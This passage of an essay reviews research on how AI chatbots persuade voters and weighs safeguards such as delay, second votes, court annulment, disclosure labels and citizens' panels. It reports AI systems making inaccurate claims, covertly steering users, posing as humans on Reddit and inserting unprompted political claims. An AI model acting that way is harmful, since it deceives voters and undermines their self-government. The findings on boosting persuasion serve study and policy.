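The Athenians built their safeguards for a small number of human speakers, who had to stand up in front of everyone. Chatbots built on large language models can now write an argument on almost any subject and answer a reader's objections in under a second. In written conversation they persuade people better than expert humans do. But their persuasive effect shrinks greatly within months, and experiments outside surveys have found much smaller effects.

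### A single conversation

The largest set of experiments came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

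The study also found that larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the listener added 0.4 points, so the study offers little support for the common fear of messages tailored to each voter. Training after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The researchers also built a scoring model that predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be and chose the best of at least twelve. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore does not need the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

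At about the same time, *Nature* published a study of real elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, while political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. They were largest, at 10 points or more, among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

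The most likely reason for the difference is that most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, the ballot measure is the better guide to an assembly that votes on particular proposals. Few Athenians are likely to have had firm opinions about Egesta before its envoys arrived.

In the reviewers' reports that *Nature* released with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer noted that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters. Another pointed out that a supporter whose support drops from 100 to 98 has not changed his vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have put some of them on their guard.

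Newer models did better against advertising than older ones. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A chat with an AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The test gave the AI an advantage, because a seven-turn conversation takes longer than a 30-to-60-second video. But an earlier test in a similar setting, with an older model, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

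### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Advertisements can't respond to a listener, so human persuaders are a harder test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. Each listener chatted by text with an AI or a human and did not know which. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, and the best performers could win £1,000.

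| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in listeners' opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 champion debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
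| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 12.9 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI did in the same two studies. Of the listeners who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

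The AI also raised more money. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years got about 7 pence more per person, and the AI got 21 pence more. These amounts are tiny, so the result is weak evidence about larger gifts or votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the information-heavy conversations that work best on opinions work less well on actions such as signing a petition.

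### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. First they coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. It let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

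In the first study, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and delayed each message by about 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This result is the study's most useful for anyone designing a procedure, because it suggests that the AI won because it could write more in the time allowed. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so nobody can say which mattered more. Typing also handicapped the human debaters, who produced about 34 words a minute. A person speaking aloud manages perhaps 150, so an Athenian orator could deliver information several times faster, but nobody has run this contest in speech.

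### Information, true and false

In both sets of experiments, the number of factual claims seems to be the main mechanism. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

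The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. Judging by the size of their improvement after coaching, the debaters must have made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made twelve, so they evidently got more out of each claim. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to use information did not help every model, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive than a plain instruction did.

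The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began opposed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

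False claims do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model that must keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, gave Scientific American the same explanation.

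Listeners cannot be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These results suggest that the precise details Aeschines complained of in Demosthenes' lies were an effective way to deceive.

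### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the *Nature* study, about a third did. The longest follow-up is in the revised version of the 2026 study. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the policy issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

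An effect of this kind would matter a great deal to a decision people make the next morning, but little to one they make a year later, unless the conversations continue. The Assembly voted when persuasion is strongest, on the day of the speeches, and so would any body that let its members consult a persuasive AI shortly before voting.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

These experiments paid people to have persuasive conversations, so they measured what happens once such a conversation has begun. A company that wanted to steer its users in secret would first have to get them talking about the subject.

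Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid people to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

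The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change that could have been due to chance. A broader index of three questions showed a small shift that was probably not due to chance. The single overt conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

Exposure was the main obstacle. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had received any argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the figure rose to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs and money, which people often discuss with chatbots. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent, so a covert campaign on those subjects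 would have had even fewer opportunities to raise them.

Even after allowing for the people whom the chatbot never reached, Velez and colleagues estimate that its covert arguments had only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but they did not change their minds more. The covert passages contained about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and these passing remarks were evidently less persuasive than a sustained argument.

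Users in the covert group were more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would have been easier to catch. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Knowing about the danger may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a short warning gave participants some protection when an AI then tried to change their minds.

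The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could change an electorate's opinion with a hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about what a determined company could do, because the instruction was deliberately mild and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a vote as close as the one on Mytilene.

### Many accounts and groups with AI members

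Another fear is that one person could run many AI accounts that pose as separate people. This happened on a small scale between November 2024 and March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed more than 1,500 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* In 43 per cent of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. Another program had guessed users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it had ended.

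The accounts collected some of the marks that forum users award to comments that change their minds, reportedly 6 to 12 each. The comments could therefore persuade someone, but the published archive has no control group, so it does not show how much difference the AI made.

The threat from larger and better coordinated groups of accounts, which researchers call swarms, is still mostly hypothetical. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, lists testing their effects as future work. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues note more recent reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

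Small experiments suggest that agreement among several AI agents is persuasive in itself. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people one at a time into a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their answers fastest and soon became more confident when all three agents disagreed with them. They changed their views least when two agents took their side and one disagreed. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as which policy to prefer. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected that they were working together, and held on to their original view more firmly.

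AI agents can also influence a group without being told to persuade. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), agents took part as ordinary members and changed what the groups agreed on. The task was not political, so the result only hints at what might happen in juries or assemblies. By contrast, the instructions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid the AI to argue for or against the policy, to praise or criticise a participant's position, or to use emotional pressure. Its role is to help people examine their own views before they talk to each other.

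### Voters who ask a chatbot for advice

A chatbot does not need to find a way to reach voters who ask it for advice. Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were asking chatbots to research their ballots and even choose a candidate. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) found chatbots recommending candidates and giving wrong information about voting.

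Requests for advice on how to vote seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent of all American conversations. That share may have risen as election day came closer.

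Voting advice from AI may help some voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should vote for. Following the advice would have moved most of them to a party closer to their own views, and people with little education or interest in politics stood to gain most. But Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard method of matching voters to parties, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two left-wing parties. The researchers found these biases extremely difficult to trace. The study tested only the advice, not whether it changed anyone's vote.

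### How an AI persuader differs from an orator

An Athenian orator could also reach 6,000 people with one speech, but he had to say the same thing to all of them and could not stop to answer each man's doubts. Talking to each of them for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in the main 2026 experiments, would take one person 1,400 hours, or 175 eight-hour working days. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, it would cost £196,000. An AI could hold all the conversations in one afternoon, probably for a few hundred pounds. A campaign can now address thousands of people at low cost and still respond to each one individually.

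The conversations are also private, so people outside a chat don't know which claims the AI made and can't correct them. Diodotus could answer Cleon because he and the voters had all heard Cleon speak. In the large experiments, each listener heard only one side. These experiments show that AI persuades better than a human when neither faces an opponent, but not what happens when the listener hears a good reply.

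The number of claims makes a reply even harder. At 37 claims per conversation, 6,000 conversations would contain about 222,000 claims. Many would be repeats, but an opponent could not check them all before a vote, even with a full record. An Athenian orator made far fewer claims, and the rival who spoke next had only one speech to answer.

Finally, an AI persuader is not a named person whom listeners could hold responsible. Athenian penalties for bad advice fell on a named proposer, and a court could fine even the citizens who stood in for politicians. The Reddit accounts had invented identities, and the listeners in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a machine. Even when people do know, responsibility could lie with the campaign that wrote the instructions or the company that trained the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could tilt a contest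 by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

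## Would delay, second votes, court review and limits on speakers work against persuasive AI?

Modern democracies already delay some votes, repeat others, let courts cancel results and set rules for campaigners. They wrote most of these rules for candidates, newspapers and broadcasters, before anyone could hold private conversations with thousands of voters at once.

### Delay

Sweden amends its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. Swiss voters receive their ballot papers and the government's explanations at least three weeks before a national vote. France forbids campaigning on the day before an election.

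A wait can weaken AI persuasion because the effect of a conversation fades. Suppose a campaign's chatbot has one conversation with a fifth of the voters and moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale of support for a proposal. Average support across the electorate rises by 2 points:

0.20 × 10 = 2

About 40 per cent of the effect was left after a month in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a month's wait cuts the gain to 0.8 points:

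0.20 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.8

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of the effect remained after five to ten months, which would leave 0.3 points. These are points of average support, not votes. A fifth of the electorate is also a generous assumption, since few people raise politics with a chatbot in ordinary use.

The campaign can also keep persuading voters during the delay. If its chatbot reaches a different fifth of the voters just before the vote, the total is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 points, more than it would have gained with no delay. If it did this every month, and the gains added up and faded at the same rate, the total would approach about 3.3 points (2 ÷ 0.6). Conversations with people it had already reached would probably achieve less. Even so, a long delay mainly hurts a campaign that can afford only one round of persuasion, and AI conversations are cheap to repeat.

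A short delay may do very little to weaken AI persuasion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was as large after 14 days as at first. Changing that attitude is different from changing an opinion on a policy, but a side test by Velez and colleagues was closer to politics. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

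A ban on campaigning the day before an election is therefore much too short for persuasion to wear off. It can stop candidates, who campaign in public, from making last-minute claims that nobody has time to answer, but officials would find it much harder to stop a chatbot that a voter opens at home. The ban also comes too late for people who have already voted by post, as most Swiss voters do.

Delay helps more when opponents use the time to reply. In November 2026 the Swiss voted on a Centre Party plan to end the "marriage penalty", the extra income tax that some couples pay because the state taxes them jointly. Le News' *Swiss voters turn against a plan to end the marriage tax penalty* (2026) reported that the plan had lost its lead by the second opinion poll of the campaign. According to La Télé's *Imposition des couples* (2026), 58.9 per cent voted against it on 29 November. The polls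 do not show whether the opponents' arguments caused the change or whether many people only started thinking about the question late. But both sides argued in public, so each could answer the other, which is impossible when the arguments reach voters in private chats.

### Second votes

Governments that lose a referendum sometimes hold another. In 1992 Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and in 1993 they accepted it after Denmark obtained exemptions. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then approved each the following year. The second question was not exactly the same, because the governments had offered voters some concessions. But they had wanted a yes all along, and would almost certainly not have held a second vote if the first had been a yes.

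In Switzerland the losing side can force another vote without the government's agreement. Any group that collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote, known as a popular initiative. In 2026 the Swiss voted twice on how to tax married couples (Romy, 2026, *Why is Switzerland voting again on the 'marriage tax penalty'?*). In March they chose to tax spouses separately. The Centre Party wanted to keep joint taxation and remove the penalty in another way. The upper house of parliament narrowly rejected its attempt to counter the March result in June (Swissinfo, 2026, *Swiss parliament rejects return to joint taxation of spouses*), and the voters rejected it in November. The party gained nothing, and the country had a second campaign on a question it had settled eight months earlier.

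A second vote several months later could correct a result produced by a single burst of AI persuasion, because most of the effect would have faded. But the second vote would have its own campaign, and a side that could afford more AI conversations than its opponents the first time could probably afford them again. AI might also make it cheaper to collect the signatures needed to force another vote. If so, losing sides would ask for second votes more often. Nothing seems to have stopped them from doing so at Athens.

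The Swedish rule avoids part of this problem. Its second vote is automatic, so neither side can choose to reopen a question only when it has lost, and an election comes before it, so opponents have time to organise. The rule suits constitutional changes, which can wait for years, but few other decisions can wait that long.

### The Swiss annulment of 2019

The Swiss had already voted on the marriage penalty on 28 February 2016, through an initiative from the Christian Democrats, the forerunners of the Centre Party. An initiative needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons, the Swiss federal states. Most cantons accepted this one, but voters rejected it by 1,664,224 to 1,609,152 (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2020). It would have passed if about 27,500 people, 0.84 per cent of those who voted, had switched sides.

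The official explanations to voters stated that about 80,000 two-income couples paid the penalty, along with some pensioners. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, records that in June 2018 the government admitted it had forgotten to count couples with children. The true figure was about 454,000. The Christian Democrats went to court, and in April 2019 the judges cancelled the result, the first time a federal vote had been cancelled.

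The judges held that the government had broken its duty to be objective and transparent. According to the University of Zurich's *Demokratie Newsletter* (2019), they annulled the vote because the gross irregularities and close result outweighed legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to rely on settled decisions. In the university's summary, it was enough that the result could possibly have been different, so nobody had to prove that the wrong number had changed 27,500 votes.

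In 2008 voters narrowly approved a reform of company taxes, and the Social Democrats later complained that the government had understated how much revenue it would cost. The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being* reports that the court dismissed this earlier complaint because the reform was already in force. The 2016 vote had gone against change, so the court could overturn it without undoing a law. A yes vote won by deception may therefore be harder to overturn than a no vote, if nobody discovers the deception before the new law takes effect.

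The annulment did not lead to a new vote on the same text. In June 2019 the Swiss Federal Council formally withdrew its confirmation of the result (*Bundesratsbeschluss über die Aufhebung der Erwahrung des Ergebnisses der Volksabstimmung*, 2019). The sponsors then withdrew the initiative, and the court allowed the withdrawal in October 2020.

The correction took more than three years, even though the judges had an easy case. There was one false number, in a document the government had sent to every voter, and the government itself had supplied the right one. An AI campaign might make different claims to each voter and leave no public copy. People often complain that courts are too slow as a safeguard. *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter on American constitutional argument, discusses the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who doubts that courts can prevent abuses of presidential power,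 because they intervene too late.

### The Romanian annulment of 2024

In the first round of Romania's presidential election, on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly came first after campaigning largely on social media. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round. The judges ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released secret intelligence reports about the online campaign. On 6 December, 12 days after the first round and two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously cancelled the whole election, this time on its own initiative.

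Dobrescu (2025) sets out the judges' grounds in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The judges found that one candidate had benefited from an opaque use of digital technology and AI and from the misuse of social media algorithms. Material promoting him lacked the marks the law required on election advertising. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which the intelligence reports contradicted. The judges did not estimate how many votes any of this changed.

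Writers on constitutional law criticised the ruling at once. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it extreme, and also unprecedented in European constitutional history, which goes too far because other European courts had cancelled presidential run-offs. Ukraine's Supreme Court cancelled one for fraud in 2004, and a different candidate won the new run-off. Austria's Constitutional Court cancelled one in 2016 because results had leaked early and postal votes had been handled carelessly, though there was no evidence of fraud, and the same man won again. The Romanian ruling was new because the judges objected to how voters had formed their opinions rather than to how officials had counted the votes.

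The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and Nicușor Dan won it in May 2025. The argument over the annulment has continued. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) places the ruling between protecting the constitution and judicial overreach. In November 2026 the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI, as Ilie (2026) reports in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*. A month later Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the annulment a black mark on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*.

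People also disagree about what the court decided. Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, reports that President Dan denied that Russian influence was the legal ground. The ruling does not explicitly mention foreign influence, which supports him, though the court relied on the intelligence reports and invoked national sovereignty. If the president still has to explain the reason two years later, the judges did not explain it well enough to the voters whose ballots they cancelled.

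### What a court would have to prove

In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to judge the Romanian case but set out strict general rules. Voters must be able to trust that their vote is final, so a court should annul an election only as a last resort. Clearly established facts must prove serious irregularities that could have affected the outcome.

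The commission did not ask for proof that the irregularities had changed the result, because that would be too hard to meet. The standard of proof varies by country. Judges in Norway and Romania must find it more likely than not that the irregularities affected the outcome, while in Estonia and Mexico a possibility is enough. Several small violations can count together. When judges act without a complaint, they have to present the evidence themselves, and secret intelligence may provide context but cannot be the only basis for their decision. In *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argues that the annulment failed these tests on procedural rights. The criticism is fair, at least for the secret reports, which the judges relied on heavily and the candidates had little chance to contest.

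The court must also find that a rule was broken, and this requirement matters even more for AI because persuading people is not against the law. The Venice Commission found it hard to see how the content of candidates' messages could justify annulment, since freedom of expression protects political statements short of such things as hate speech. Election laws do already forbid secret funding and unlabelled advertising. A court could therefore annul a vote over a chatbot's campaigning only with evidence that someone had hidden who paid for it, used illegal money or broken a duty of disclosure.

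The judges would then have to compare the chatbot's reach with the margin. In the Swiss vote of 2016, for example, about 27,500 people would have had to switch sides to change the result. One open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. At that rate, a campaign would need conversations with about 131,000 people, or 4 per cent of those who voted. If 40 per cent of the effect remained on voting day, it would need to reach about 328,000. Covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point, so a campaign using it would have to work on about 2.75 million people, or 84 per cent of the voters.

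These figures are rough, because they come from people paid to talk about basic income, not from the Swiss electorate. They do show that a court would most need records of how many voters the chatbot spoke to, how openly it argued and how long before the vote. The company that ran the chatbot would have most of this information, and might be abroad. Without it, judges would have to guess, and a careful court would usually let the result stand.

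A campaign that expected to lose could also exploit annulment by secretly running a clumsy AI operation in favour of its opponent and then exposing it. The Venice Commission warned that judges may struggle to connect online support with the candidate who benefits from it. It also noted that in most of its member states, a candidate whose violations led to an election being cancelled could stand in the new one. Barring such candidates would deter cheating, but it would make a planted operation more rewarding.

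### Labels and disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

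| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it. Even without one, 98 to 99 per cent of participants realised they were talking to an AI. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose. People who read it thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were no angrier and did not leave sooner.

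Labels on written messages have done no better. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that short policy arguments moved readers by 9.74 points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, points out that this study used data from 2024 and less divisive subjects. The newer study agrees with it, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of either design.

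Telling people the chatbot's aim also has limits. Even with the fuller notice, the chatbot moved opinion by 6 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. They tested the notice only once, and readers who saw it often might learn to ignore it, as they ignore cookie banners. A campaign could also write a false notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want notices to be binding and open to audit.

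Few campaigns would volunteer that they use a persuasive chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in Britain and the United States to judge descriptions of campaign contact. Respondents found contact less acceptable if its purpose was to persuade, and also if an AI did the talking, and in each case they trusted the organisation behind it less. A campaign that admits to using a persuasive chatbot therefore becomes less persuasive and damages its reputation. Disclosure will work only if the law requires it and someone checks that campaigns comply.

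### Speed limits and equal time

The Athenian water-clock closely resembles the limit on length and speed that erased the AI's lead over coached debaters in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But under that limit, listeners felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100, and found the AI more human-like. A speed limit would therefore deprive people of some information and might make an unlabelled AI harder to recognise.

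Slowing a chatbot down would not stop it from talking to a million people at the same time. The water-clock could make a contest fair because each side gave its speeches to the same jurors, one after the other. Limits on campaign spending would address the number of conversations more directly, but they assume that reaching more people costs more money, which is hardly true of AI. A cap on the number of voters a campaign's chatbots may contact would be more direct still, though officials could enforce it only against campaigns that registered their chatbots.

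The Athenian rule also required equal time. American broadcasters that give airtime to one candidate must offer the same opportunity to that candidate's rivals. The Venice Commission holds that equality of opportunity also applies to digital technology and AI in campaigns, and recommends independent audits to check that platforms' algorithms do not favour one side. In a private chat, equal time might mean requiring the chatbot to present the strongest opposing argument or pass the voter to the other side's chatbot. Nobody knows how much this would reduce the AI's effect.

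### The rules in force

European law covers parts of the problem. The AI Act requires a chatbot to identify itself as AI. A 2024 regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to label their political ads, name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose the audience. It does not govern AI chatbots, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its approach would suit them better than a label. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, suggests that some manipulation of voters could fall under that ban. A chatbot that overwhelms a voter with accurate facts probably would not, since it deceives nobody and the harm would be hard to define.

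American rules mostly concern false identity. A 2018 California law bans using a bot to influence people's votes by misleading them about its artificial identity. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in automated phone calls count as artificial, so callers generally need consent. The same year the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule for AI in campaign advertising and relied on its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates. Under rules like these, a chatbot identified as a machine can argue with a voter for any length of time without disclosing who is trying to change the voter's mind.

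Liability could fill some of this gap, as it did in Athens, if the law made one identifiable sponsor responsible for everything a campaign's chatbot tells voters. It would work best against open persuasion by companies and registered campaigns. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would need to persuade openly to have a large effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate than covert persuasion. Liability would not reach a foreign government or an anonymous operator.

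Punishing false claims would probably not make AI much less persuasive, since true claims persuade about as well. It would still be worth doing, because listeners seldom notice false claims and the people who build and run chatbots can check them.

### The free-speech objection

Every limit on persuasive AI also limits what some people can say and what others can hear. Someone who uses a chatbot to argue for lower taxes is taking part in politics, and many voters want the information chatbots provide. Officials who can decide which arguments are manipulative could use that power against their critics. Panagopoulou supports checking and marking false news but asks who would control the process, and on what principles. US courts have been sceptical of such limits. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it violated the constitutional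 protection of speech.

Supporters of regulation can answer that a duty to disclose forbids no argument and applies equally to every side. Voters already expect to know who paid for a political advertisement. A sponsor could still publish the same claims under his own name, but he could no longer hide his purpose from the people he is trying to persuade. This reply strongly supports disclosure and funding rules. It gives weaker support to caps on speed or volume, which would also restrict a small charity that could not otherwise afford to reach voters, and it does not justify letting officials judge whether arguments are true.

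Disclosure also makes the speaker less persuasive, however. In the British experiment, it halved the chatbot's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that governments and other institutions might want to use chatbots to inform the public, and would face the same suspicion. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how the notice changes people's judgement, which their experiment did not settle. It may make readers better at rejecting weak or false arguments, or it may only make them more suspicious of every argument, which would protect whatever they already believed.

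## Can a randomly chosen citizens' panel resist persuasive AI?

Delays, court review and disclosure rules all leave the decision with an electorate that chatbots can reach one voter at a time. Modern citizens' panels instead have a small group of ordinary people study the question first, in a setting that campaigners cannot easily enter. Ireland used them before it changed its constitution on same-sex marriage and abortion, and Brussels and Paris now have permanent ones, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note in *Maximally Random Sortition*.

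### From the invitation to the vote

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, describe how organisers usually choose a panel. The organisers invite a random sample of the population, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Some groups accept much more often than others, so a simple lottery among the volunteers would produce a lopsided panel. Organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender or political leaning, and a computer program draws a panel that meets them. Panel members hear advocates and experts, question them, discuss the evidence with the help of moderators, and vote on their conclusions.

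Athenian jurors, like modern panel members, came from a pool of volunteers, but they gave a final verdict within a day and without discussion. Modern panel members spend days on one question and usually only give advice. They have to know the dates in advance to arrange time off work.

Modern panels are also much smaller than Athenian juries, which Athens made hard to corrupt partly by making them large. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*, and some panels have about twenty. Someone who wants a majority on a panel of 24 needs to win over only 13 people, and a chatbot could talk to all 24 in a few minutes if its operator knew who they were.

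### Oregon's panels for voters

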